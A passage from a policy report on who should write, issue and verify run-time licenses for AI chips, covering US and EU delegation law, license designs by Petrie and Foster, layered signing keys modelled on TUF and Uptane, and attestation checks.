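A legislature can decide what a timing limit is for, but it cannot sensibly vote on the exact number of milliseconds. A few matters seem too important to leave to the agency that will use the rule-making power.

The statute should state the purposes for which licenses may be used. A run-time license introduced to stop smuggling could also be used in a tariff dispute, and unless the statute rules that out, an owner who meets every technical condition would have no grounds to object. Congress should also name the kinds of restriction that a policy may contain. Location, ownership and cluster size are plausible candidates. A power to inspect customers' data or to refuse certain research topics is much more intrusive, and an engineer should not be able to add it by defining a new field in a file.

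Appeal rights need particular attention because licenses are short. If each license lasts 30 days and an appeal takes 60, the provider loses at least a month of a chip's work even when it wins. The statute could let a chip keep running during an appeal unless BIS shows specific evidence of diversion. Congress would have to write this protection explicitly because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes federal agencies consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge those rules in court.

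Expiry dates would make Congress revisit the powers themselves. They matter most for emergency rules, which officials rarely hurry to repeal.

Recent experience with AI models suggests that a duty to publish the rules should be written into statute. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 and declined to make it public. The framework is officially voluntary, but the think tank argues that it is voluntary "in name only". If so, developers are following a rule that outsiders cannot read. A letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), asks for a statutory framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded". The senators argue, partly on commercial grounds, that American companies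 and their customers need to know the rules before they invest. The same argument applies to the cloud provider, which bought 10,000 chips on the assumption that they would keep running.

The power to set numerical thresholds is the hardest to assign. Officials can't quietly change a number in a statute, but the number becomes outdated, and Congress is slow to replace it. An amendment on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would measure chip performance by the export control list as it stood on January 1, 2026, even if BIS later changed the list. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a tracker's summary of another chip bill, describes a similar freeze as of December 15, 2025. Under that bill, the parameters could change 18 months after a required national security strategy if a policy committee approved by majority vote.

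The freeze restrains BIS, perhaps intentionally, because an agency that can redefine "performance" can loosen export controls without admitting it. A range would work better for run-time policies. Congress could set a limit, for example that no policy may treat an unanswered check as a violation in less than seven days, and let the regulator choose any longer period after public notice. Owners could then plan for the worst case, and the regulator could still revise the period as it learned from its errors.

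### How three bills divide the work

Three bills on frontier AI show different ways for Congress to assign these powers. All three regulate the companies that develop AI models, so none would directly create a license for a chip, but each must specify who writes the standards, who tests against them and who can stop a product. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

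| Power | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The government, with binding force | The new regulator, through its evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
| Testing | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer needs approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model |

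The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, gives the government the most power and divides it the least, because one department would set the standards, do the testing and order the halt. When the sponsors released an outline in November, they promised "strong government oversight and due process" and mentioned civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). However, the emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months, so the Commerce Secretary could halt models more than a year before the ordinary standards applied.

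One clause of the SAFE draft nearly covers chips. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office, require developers to observe limits "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most measurable of those inputs, so CAISI could perhaps cap how much of it a developer uses and ask for chip attestations as proof. But the duty would fall on the developer, and a cloud provider that only rents out chips might have no obligations to CAISI.

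Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles a license, since no advanced model could go on sale without approval. But a regulator might see a few dozen advanced models a year and could consider each one, while nobody could consider each of the provider's 122,000 annual renewals. Officials therefore have to make their judgments about chips in advance, in the policy file, whereas a regulator of models can decide case by case.

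The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), which Representative Lori Trahan later revised, leaves the most rule-making to companies. Developers would write their own safety frameworks and set the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. A new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks and license the independent organizations that assess them. Each organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods, but the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate and the organization independent of the AI industry. A similar independence test for chips would disqualify Nvidia.

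The July text also restricts how the regulator can define a frontier model. It sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but never lower it. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and must take into account advances in algorithms. But better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction assures companies that the definition won't expand to cover smaller training runs, but as a result the definition may miss models that present catastrophic risk.

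Any new threshold would need public notice and comment, and would take effect at least 180 days after publication. This process is a sound default for a chip policy's definition of a cluster, but it would be far too slow for correcting a faulty time limit that was shutting down data centers that were following the rules.

A small error in the same text shows why translation needs a reviewer. Several clauses cite "subsection (l) of section 2" for the definition of a frontier model, but the definitions in section 2 are numbered, and the right one is number 12. A judge would work out that l, the twelfth letter, refers to number 12, but a program that looked up the reference literally would find nothing, and an engineer would have to decide what Congress meant.

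### Private rule-makers in American law

A statute that leaves decisions to BIS must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied that test generously, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935. Giving those decisions to a private company carries more legal risk.

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) is the leading case. Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half of its miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rule were private competitors of the people who had to obey it, and their interests could easily conflict.

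Congress tried again with a different arrangement, in which boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

The power to change a proposal can matter as much as the power to reject it. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a law under which a private authority wrote safety rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. Within weeks, Congress amended the law so that the commission could write and modify rules itself. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

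The most useful precedent for chips is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit company administers it. Every quarter the company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge that telecommunications carriers must pay. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. The company advised the FCC and administered the fund, but the FCC kept the power to decide. It appointed the company's board and approved its budget, and carriers could ask it to review the company's decisions afresh.

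The FCC's rules also bar the company from making policy or interpreting unclear provisions, which it must refer to the FCC. The same limits provide a fairly precise test of whether a chip vendor is making rules.

If Nvidia writes the policy without real review by BIS, and breaking it is punishable by law, the arrangement looks like *Carter*. Some of Nvidia's largest customers, such as Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, so Nvidia would be making binding rules for its competitors. If Nvidia only drafts the policy and BIS can amend it before signing, the arrangement looks like the coal boards of 1940, and a court would probably accept it.

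If Nvidia *interprets* the policy, the result depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose the file does not say whether two linked buildings count as one cluster. Nvidia could refer the question to BIS, as the fund's administrator would have to. It could also give a provisional answer and let the provider appeal to BIS, which seems defensible as long as BIS decides the appeal without deferring to Nvidia. Letting Nvidia give the final answer would be much harder to defend.

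If Nvidia only applies the policy, by running servers that compare a reply time with BIS's limit, a court would have little to object to.

None of this restricts Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence as a condition of doing business, because a company needs no delegated authority to choose its terms of sale. The constitutional question arises when the government gives Nvidia's judgment legal force, for example by treating a failed Fleet Intelligence check as conclusive proof of an export violation.

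The constitutional minimum is also quite low. Under the FCC's rules, the company's estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The challengers argued that this made the FCC's approval a rubber stamp, but the Court upheld the scheme. A designer who wants BIS to read the policy therefore can't rely on constitutional law to require that. Requiring a signature helps a little, because if the verifier rejects unsigned files, a file can't become valid just because BIS does nothing, though an official can still sign without reading.

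### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

European law addresses a similar concern but sets a different limit. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidize imported scrap metal. It left the operation of this scheme to two bodies in Brussels set up under private law. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levy it was charged.

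In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the European Court of Justice ruled for the company. It held that the High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use a court could check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility to people whom the treaty had not chosen. The private bodies also had to meet the duties that would have bound the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons for a decision.

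The High Authority had kept a right to refuse approval of the bodies' decisions, but the Court held that this was not enough. American courts mostly ask whether the government has the final say, while under *Meroni* it also matters how much judgment the delegate exercises before the government decides.

The doctrine later softened, but mainly for public agencies. In a 2014 case that the United Kingdom brought against the Parliament and the Council, the Court upheld the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) during a financial emergency. The Court accepted this power, despite its large economic effects, because the legislation set conditions for its use and courts could review the result. For instance, ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability, and only if national authorities had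 not dealt with the threat adequately. It also had to review each measure at least every three months, and any measure it did not renew lapsed. The Court pointed out that ESMA was a public body created by the EU legislature, unlike the private bodies in *Meroni*.

A vendor would gain little from that relaxation. If the European Commission let Nvidia *write* a chip policy, Nvidia would decide how to balance catching smugglers against the risk of accusing honest owners, which is the kind of discretion *Meroni* forbids. Letting Nvidia *interpret* the policy would be unsafe for the same reason whenever the interpretation involved weighing one goal against another, as defining a cluster does. Nvidia could *apply* a fixed time limit, because a court can check arithmetic, but it would have to give the owner reasons for a failure. A new EU agency for AI chips could have more freedom, including an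 emergency power to restrict chips, if the legislation set conditions as tight as ESMA's.

*Meroni* binds the EU's own institutions, but national authorities issue most export licenses in Europe. If a German or Dutch agency delegated work to a vendor, its own country's constitutional law would apply first.

### Whether export law already allows run-time licenses

BIS could avoid a long wait if the 2018 act already lets it require run-time licenses. The argument that it does starts from export licenses, to which BIS routinely attaches conditions. A buyer or seller who violates a condition breaks the law, and the regulations let BIS revise, suspend or revoke an export license without notice. One such condition could require each chip to renew a run-time license every 30 days, and an exporter could refuse it by not exporting.

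BIS has set conditions that last well beyond the sale. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 diffusion framework, some foreign buyers could receive advanced chips without an individual export license if they first certified how they would use them. Among other things, they promised not to rent the chips to companies from outside a list of favored countries for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. More recently, Lawfare described a rule on chip sales to China that requires exporters to certify that their customers vet their own users. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms.

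The act's wording also helps, because it covers transfers within a foreign country, which it defines to include a change in an item's end use or end user. If the provider began renting its chips to a weapons laboratory, BIS could argue that the end use had changed and that a run-time license was a way of detecting the change. A catch-all clause also lets Commerce take other action necessary to carry out the act's purposes.

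On the other hand, running a chip is not an export, a re-export or a transfer. Under a run-time license, a provider that keeps the same chips in the same building for the same customers would still need new permission every month. The act also lets the executive branch control certain activities by Americans, such as helping to build nuclear or chemical weapons, but ordinary computing is not one of them. In 2009, BIS itself advised a company that renting out computing power was a service rather than an export. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

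A run-time license also differs in kind from the promises buyers made about their conduct under the diffusion framework. BIS could punish buyers who broke those promises, whereas a run-time license would disable the chip before anyone had proved a breach. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act would not limit BIS's powers under the 2018 act, but it would make it harder to argue that Congress had implicitly approved remote shutdown.

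On June 12, 2026, Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked which legal authorities it had relied on (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). LawAI, a group that studies AI law, called the authorities "potentially legally questionable" and said the company had received no due process, but took no position on whether the decision was wise. The episode does not establish what the law allows, but it suggests that Commerce is willing to stretch its authority and that BIS might act first and leave the affected company to find a remedy.

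That company might not find one. Because the 2018 act exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review, a challenger would need a constitutional claim or proof that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. Courts are reluctant to find that an agency has exceeded its powers in matters of national security. A foreign cloud provider would be in an even weaker position than Anthropic, since foreign companies abroad have few rights under the US Constitution. Nvidia could sue in its place, but Nvidia needs BIS's approval for future sales.

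The case for BIS is strongest for new exports, if the run-time license only enforces the location and use terms already in the export license. It is much weaker for chips bought before such terms existed. BIS could perhaps revise the old export licenses, but some of those chips left the United States without needing one, and many lack firmware that could enforce a run-time license. For chips in American data centers that stay with American owners, the act gives BIS almost no authority, because nobody has exported them. Representative Foster's planned bill to require licenses for operating advanced GPUs would have to create that authority.

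## Assigning the power to issue licenses

A law requiring AI chips to have a license to run would also have to name an issuer. The right issuer depends on how much judgment goes into each license, which depends on how often a chip needs a new one. Published proposals range from twice a day to twice a year.

### How a chip gets a license

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, sought the simplest system that a vendor could add to existing chips within a year. His license is a small file containing the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. His example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

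Before accepting a license, the chip checks that the issuer's signature is valid, that the ID is its own and that the license number is higher than any it has used before. The last check prevents an owner from using the same license twice. The chip then records the number and adds the license's cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it finds another license.

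The issuer can sign licenses in advance, so an owner could keep several months' worth in reserve. A reserve keeps the chips running if the issuer's servers fail, but it also lets a dishonest owner keep using them after the issuer has refused to send more licenses. Petrie suggests that, before sending new licenses, the issuer demand an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

A later design moves the license check from firmware into the chip's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of "security blocks" on each chip. Each block receives licenses and controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition. An attacker trying to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the circuits around them undamaged.

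1. When the chip powers up, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random one-time number.
2. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs each number with its private key and returns the signatures, which are the licenses.
4. The block checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit, and checks that the number is the one it generated. If both checks pass, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
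5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits. At zero it stops permitting them.

The owner only carries messages in this process. Altering a license makes it invalid, and withholding it stops the owner's own chip. The messages don't have to travel over the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes delivering licenses on a physical drive to chips with no network connection.

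The embedded design requires an issuer that is available day and night, because any power cut, even one lasting a second, resets every allowance to zero and the owner then needs new licenses. Under the firmware design, an issuer that signs licenses in advance could work office hours.

The one-time numbers also do not show which chip produced them, because the blocks in Petrie's main design hold no secret. This does leave an attacker nothing to extract. But if the cloud provider with 10,000 chips shipped 500 of them across the border, the buyer could email those chips' numbers back, and the provider could submit them with the rest. To prevent this, the issuer would need an attestation that covers the numbers and is signed with the chip's identity key, so the issuer would depend on the verifier.

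Petrie leaves open who should issue licenses. In a footnote, Petrie puts the question outside the paper's scope but mentions two options: domestic regulators, or countries that have joined an international agreement.

### The number of licenses

Petrie's embedded design assumes one million chips, 1,000 blocks on each chip and two licenses per block per day. Because every block needs its own license, the issuer would sign two billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. If each chip needed only one license at a time, the issuer would sign two million a day, or about 23 a second.

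Over five years, those factors give 3.65 trillion licenses, about a tenth of the 36 trillion stated in the paper. The error does not affect the security argument, because a random 128-bit number is extremely unlikely to repeat with either total, but an issuer that planned its servers around the paper's figure would buy about ten times as many as it needed.

The number of governed chips may exceed one million. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that US production in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. If that many chips needed licenses, the issuer would have to sign about 160,000 licenses a second.

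The average also understates the capacity an issuer needs. After a power cut at the provider's data center, 10,000 chips would need ten million licenses at once. An issuer that could sign only 23,000 licenses a second would take seven minutes to restart them, even if it served nobody else. Restarting all one million chips would take 12 hours.

A modest group of servers can sign this fast, but officials cannot, even though each chip needs only one decision because all its blocks pass or fail together. An official who spent ten minutes on each chip could decide 48 cases in an eight-hour day. The table shows how many officials one million chips would require at that rate, assuming no weekends or holidays.

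| Time between renewals | Decisions per day | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5,500 | 114 |
| 30 days | 33,000 | 694 |
| 12 hours | 2,000,000 | 41,667 |

Officials can decide about whole fleets, though. If the million chips belonged to 100 owners with 10,000 each, and each owner needed a new approval every 90 days, four officials dividing the fleets among themselves could spend two full working days on each one. Real fleets vary in size, and many small owners would add to the work, but officials could still make decisions at the fleet level. People can therefore approve policies and batches of chips, but software has to issue the individual licenses.

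### Clerical and discretionary issuance

Issuance is clerical if anyone who meets the published conditions gets a license, and discretionary if the issuer may refuse someone who meets them. Driver's licenses are mostly clerical, because an applicant who passes the test gets one whatever the examiner thinks of them.

Proposals for chips often mix questions a program can check with questions that require judgment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let authorities consider how risky AI development looks at the time, the owner's legal position, and whether the owner has followed safety rules when a chip's license comes up for renewal. A program can check whether an owner holds a valid export license. But reasonable officials could disagree about the current level of risk, and a program could only apply a guess someone had made earlier.

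The best argument for discretion is that some good reasons for refusing a license can't be detected from the chip. Petrie and colleagues cite the example of a developer that has violated a regulation. BIS might also learn from an informant that the cloud provider's new owner is a front for a Chinese company, and no list of conditions written in advance would cover every such case.

These decisions, however, nearly always concern the owner rather than a single chip, so an official can suspend approval for the whole fleet with one signed decision. The software would then refuse the provider's renewals on the clerical ground that the fleet no longer had an approval. This leaves discretion to an official who has time to exercise it and whom the owner can identify.

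Unclear cases need their own rule. The software could grant a license, refuse it on one of a few listed grounds, or refer the case to an official and issue a short license in the meantime. If a million chips were each checked for location once a month and one check in a thousand failed by mistake, officials would receive about 33 mistaken failures a day, which one person could handle. If the check ran at every 12-hour renewal, they would receive 2,000 a day. A designer who wants short licenses should therefore check location less often than the chips renew, or allow several attempts before counting a failure.

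The issuer's role could also be purely clerical. It would have to sign every properly formed request, and would gain only a record of which chips were running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a licensing system could give the party checking compliance "visibility but not veto power". This might reassure a country that feared a rival would switch off its data centers. But the chips would still stop if the issuer failed to sign as required, so the country would also want a reserve of licenses or a second issuer.

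Clerical issuance suits an organization that can keep servers running around the clock and has no stake in whether a license is granted. If issuance involves discretion, a public authority is a better fit, because a legislature can question the authority and a court can, at least in principle, review its decisions. American law on delegating government power to private bodies also favors this split.

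### What a refusal needs

BIS is exempt from most ordinary procedural rules, so export law provides few protections that a designer could borrow. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered for the defense bill in June, would extend the same exemption to the new chip rules. A statute creating run-time licenses would therefore have to set out the owner's rights itself.

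Owners who are refused a license need reasons specific enough to act on. If the issuer states that chip 4,812 answered none of the challenges from three named servers between March 3 and March 10, the provider can check for a broken cable. A refusal that reads only "Did not meet policy requirements" is useless to the provider. The issuer should also identify the version of the policy it applied. If the evidence came from an informant, BIS may have to withhold it from the owner, but a judge or a reviewer with a security clearance could still examine it.

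The issuer should record each request as soon as it arrives, so that ignoring a request leaves a trace. It should then add the attestation result, the decision, and the name of the official or software that made it. Uptane, a project that secures software updates for cars, recommends in its deployment guide that automated processes be able to read records and add new ones but not change or delete them. The issuer's software should have the same limits. The software's administrators could override these limits, so another organization should hold a copy of the records. Comparing that copy with the licenses found on chips would also expose forgeries, which would have no matching request.

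If the issuer misses a deadline for deciding on a license, the owner may gain a legal right to run its chips, because some laws treat an agency's silence as approval. The chips still won't run without a valid signature, so the owner needs a reserve license signed in advance, which a court or another trusted party could hold and release when the deadline passes. This is easy with Petrie's firmware design. In his main embedded design, a license can't be signed in advance because it must cover a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet, so someone other than the issuer would need a key that the blocks accept.

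An appeal has to be decided before the license expires. With a 30-day license, the provider could apply on day 10, receive a decision by day 13 and have an appeal decided by day 27. A 12-hour license is too short for these steps, so the owner should instead be able to appeal the loss of the 90-day fleet approval. The short licenses should continue until that appeal is decided, unless BIS shows specific evidence of diversion.

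*Resourced Authority*, the theoretical model of licensing for AI agents, supports a similar approach. It recommends halting agents through a "pause-and-review with due process" instead of an instant kill switch, and it lets people challenge a finding of harm before a slower and more trusted body. It also requires more support to start an agent than to keep one running. BIS could examine license applications for new fleets more strictly than renewals, because refusing a renewal interrupts work that customers have already paid for.

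A refusal would also do less damage if the chip slowed down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a proposal from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which an expired license cuts a chip to 1% of its performance. RAND compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. At 1%, the provider's 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. That might be enough to save customers' files and move them elsewhere, but not to train a leading AI model. Smugglers would also keep 1% of their chips' performance, which seems acceptable in exchange for making mistakes less harmful.

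### Offline keys that authorize and online keys that issue

A key that signs 23,000 licenses a second has to be on a networked computer, where thieves can try to reach it. In Petrie's embedded design, the chips accept that key directly, and the matching public key is permanently built into their circuits. A thief who copied the private key could license every chip that accepts it for as long as the chips lasted, because nobody could replace the public key. Congress would also have trouble moving the power to a new issuer, since it could not be sure that the old one had destroyed every copy of the private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage to one batch, and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

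Software distributors solved a similar problem with layers of keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes TUF, a widely used design for secure updates. Its root role signs the list of keys that users should trust for every other role. The targets role signs the fingerprints of approved files, and the snapshot role records which lists of files belong together. The timestamp role identifies the latest snapshot. Its signatures expire quickly, so a server renews them automatically with an online key, while the more powerful keys can stay offline. A thief who steals only the timestamp key cannot approve a malicious file.

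Working systems follow this pattern. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* describes a setup with several offline root keys, each held by a different person, and one online key. In its example, all five holders of an organization's root keys must take part in a ceremony before the service starts.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers that need different software. It separates approving software from choosing which vehicle receives it. People with offline keys approve software in an "Image repository", perhaps every two weeks or every month. An automated "Director" with online keys then tells each car which approved software to install. The car's main computer installs an update only if both the repository and the Director have signed for it. An attacker who controlled the Director could send a car the wrong approved software but could not add their own.

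AI chips could use the same separation. Officials would decide offline which policies and fleets are valid, and a server would decide which chip receives the next license. The lifetimes in this table are illustrative, although Uptane also suggests about a year for root signatures.

| Key | Where it is kept | What it signs | How long the signature lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Offline, divided among several officials | The list of other keys that chips should trust | One year |
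| Policy key | Offline, with the policy signer | The policy | Until its end date |
| Batch key | Offline, with the officials who approve fleets | An owner's list of chips, and the online key that may license them | 90 days |
| Issuing key | Online, on the issuer's servers | Licenses for chips on an approved list | 12 hours of work |

Before running, a chip would check that a valid issuing key had signed its license, that the batch key had approved that issuing key, and that its ID was on the approved list. A thief with the issuing key could keep approved chips running until their 90 days ended, but could not get an unlisted chip to run.

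Even with that protection, the thief could sign enough 12-hour licenses in a single afternoon to run the approved chips for years. Each chip therefore needs a limit on how much allowance it can store, perhaps two days' worth. *Resourced Authority* includes such a limit, a maximum built into the hardware that no license can exceed.

Under the same model, a slow online process should run once per licensing period to determine whether the work is authorized and, if so, sign a license. A fast process on the chip should then meter each operation against that license without contacting anyone. If each operation needed online approval, every network fault would interrupt the chip. In this model, whoever holds the license signing key is the real governing authority. In the layered version, most of that authority moves to the people who hold the root and batch keys, leaving much less with the server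 that issues licenses.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Petrie's security blocks are simple by design, and simple devices are the weak point in Uptane. Some small computers in cars lack the capacity to check both signatures, so they check only the Director's. Uptane warns that someone who stole the Director's key could make those computers install malicious software. A security block that checked only the issuing key would be vulnerable in the same way.

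Expiry dates are also hard to enforce, because a device has to know the date. Uptane requires every car computer that receives updates to have a secure source of time. Petrie's blocks count operations and, as he describes them, have no clock. A larger security processor on the chip could check the dates for all the blocks, but then an attacker would have one target instead of thousands. The alternative is to make each block more complex, which uses more of the chip and makes design errors more likely. Petrie's 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, so the chip probably has space for some extra checks.

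Expiry is also more dangerous for chips than for cars. A car whose software approvals expire misses an update but keeps driving, whereas a chip stops when its license expires. Uptane suggests that the Director's signatures last about a day, but with a comparable limit on fleet approvals, one missed signing session would cause a mass shutdown. Officials should sign the next 90-day approval about a month before the old one ends.

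Recovery from key theft is also slower for chips. If someone steals the Director's keys, Uptane's guide advises the manufacturer to replace them and consider having owners bring their cars to a dealership. The equivalent for chips would be a visit from a technician, which the provider might allow for its 10,000 chips but a smuggler would not.

### Foster's six-month licenses

In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Representative Foster (2025) proposed a system with much longer licenses, which owners might renew every six months. Chips would check for a valid license whenever they start up and would not start without one. He said that Nvidia's modules already contain a trusted timer that could enforce the expiry date.

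The plan requires a chip that accepts only approved startup software. Foster said that Nvidia's public documents were unclear about whether a debugging mode could bypass that check, and argued that exported chips must not have such a mode. His version also appears to check the license only at startup, so a smuggler could keep using a chip after the license expires by never restarting it. Checking the license during operation, as both of Petrie's designs do, would prevent this.

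Six months is a long time for a stolen chip to keep working. Foster described a data center in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. Under six-month licenses with evenly spread renewal dates, those chips would have worked for another three months on average. But six-month licenses also give the issuer time to explain a refusal and the owner time to appeal. If owners applied early, a week-long failure at the issuer would stop few chips.

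Foster also wants to use renewals to enforce other duties. If a company stopped reporting how it used its chips, officials could raise this when its license came up for renewal. That is reasonable if a published rule makes reporting a condition of the license. Without such a rule, officials could use the renewal to demand almost anything, and a company with thousands of chips at stake would find it hard to refuse.

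He has been cautious about requiring any of this. In the talk, he said the bill he was cosponsoring would have the government study time-limited licenses but not mandate them. Huizenga's June 2026 text still includes a study of ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which could cover run-time licenses, though it does not name them.

### Vendor, regulator or independent issuer

A vendor has the servers, engineers and sales records to start issuing licenses sooner than anyone else. But Petrie argued in 2024 that vendors should probably not decide who gets a license, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, refusing a customer brings bad publicity, which could lead a vendor to refuse too rarely. A vendor could also refuse too often. Nvidia could delay renewals for a cloud provider that had started buying a competitor's chips, and the provider might struggle to prove why.

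Petrie proposed that owners apply to the regulator, by email if necessary, and that the regulator sign the licenses and pass them to the vendor for delivery. The vendor could then delay a license but not create one. This works well for firmware licenses signed in advance. With the embedded design, the regulator would have to run a signing service continuously, which is an unusual job for an export control agency.

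A regulator is the natural party to make discretionary decisions, but it is also the most likely to use licenses for political ends. If BIS both approved fleets and ran the issuing server, it could deny one provider or shut down every chip abroad without anyone else's cooperation. Foster raised this objection himself, arguing that other democracies would not accept a system in which the US president alone decided who could keep running their chips. He proposed dividing the issuing key among several countries.

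An independent issuer, such as a nonprofit, would have less reason to favor either side. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, already does a similar but simpler job. Its software automatically issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections to anyone who shows that they control the web address. But an independent issuer needs money, and if it depended on fees from one large vendor or on an annual grant from BIS, it would have a reason to please them. It would also be a poor judge of secret evidence about a front company and would have no legal authority to act on it.

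The best division gives the batch key to the regulator, BIS, and the issuing key to an independent organization that must license every chip on an approved list. The vendor would supply the chip IDs and could deliver the messages. BIS could refuse a fleet, but only openly, in a signed decision that the owner could appeal. The issuer could wrongly refuse individual chips, but the request log would record this, and the issuer could not license a chip that BIS had never approved. The vendor would have no formal say in any license, but it could bypass this arrangement if it alone controlled the firmware key.

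## Assigning the checking of attestation and deciding who pays for it

An honest issuer could still keep smuggled chips running, because it has to trust the verifier's report that each chip is in the right country. The verifier, in turn, trusts other parties for much of the information behind that report.

### One check from chip to verdict

Suppose chip 4,812, one of the cloud provider's 10,000, is due for a new license.

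1. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report of its firmware and settings, with a certificate in which Nvidia vouches for the chip's public key.
2. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the firmware's fingerprint with the expected values that Nvidia publishes.
3. Servers in known places, called landmarks, time the chip's replies. The operator of the landmarks sends those times to the verifier.
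4. The verifier applies the checking policy, which sets the longest acceptable reply time and the oldest acceptable firmware. If BIS owns the policy file, the policy comes from BIS.
5. The verifier signs a verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) that includes the time of the check and the version of the policy.

| What goes into the check | Who supplies it | What a false version could do |
|---|---|---|
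| Certificate | The vendor | Make an ordinary computer pass as a chip |
| Expected firmware values | The vendor | Approve firmware that misreports |
| Reply times | The operator | Make a chip seem nearer or farther away |
| Checking policy | BIS, as policy signer | Pass or fail chips against the published rule |
| Verdict | The verifier | Override all of the above |

If a university laboratory took over from Nvidia as verifier, it would have no chip sales to protect, but the first two rows of the table would stay the same. The laboratory couldn't tell a false expected value from a true one, because a fingerprint doesn't show what the firmware does. If a dishonest Nvidia employee added the fingerprint of firmware that misreports a chip's settings to the expected values, the laboratory would find a match and sign a pass.

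### Depending less on the vendor

The expected values are easier to check than the certificates. Nvidia could show the source code of each firmware version to a second laboratory, which would read it, compile it and check that the result has the published fingerprint. Compiling the same code twice often gives slightly different results, for example because the compiler inserts the date, so Nvidia would first have to make its process repeatable. It would also have to let outsiders read valuable code, perhaps on Nvidia's premises. The laboratory might still miss a well-hidden flaw, but a dishonest employee would find it much harder to get one past outside reviewers than to add a fingerprint to the list of expected values.

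A certificate records something that happened in a factory, often years before anyone relies on it. An outside observer at the factory could compare the number of chips finished with the number of certificates issued. If the factory finished 100,000 chips and Nvidia issued 100,500 certificates, Nvidia would have to explain the extra 500.

This count would expose certificates for chips that do not exist, but not copies of a real chip's key. A registry would help detect those copies. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) describes a central list of each chip's identifier, buyer and location. If machines in two distant cities used the same identifier on the same afternoon, at least one of them would not contain the real chip.

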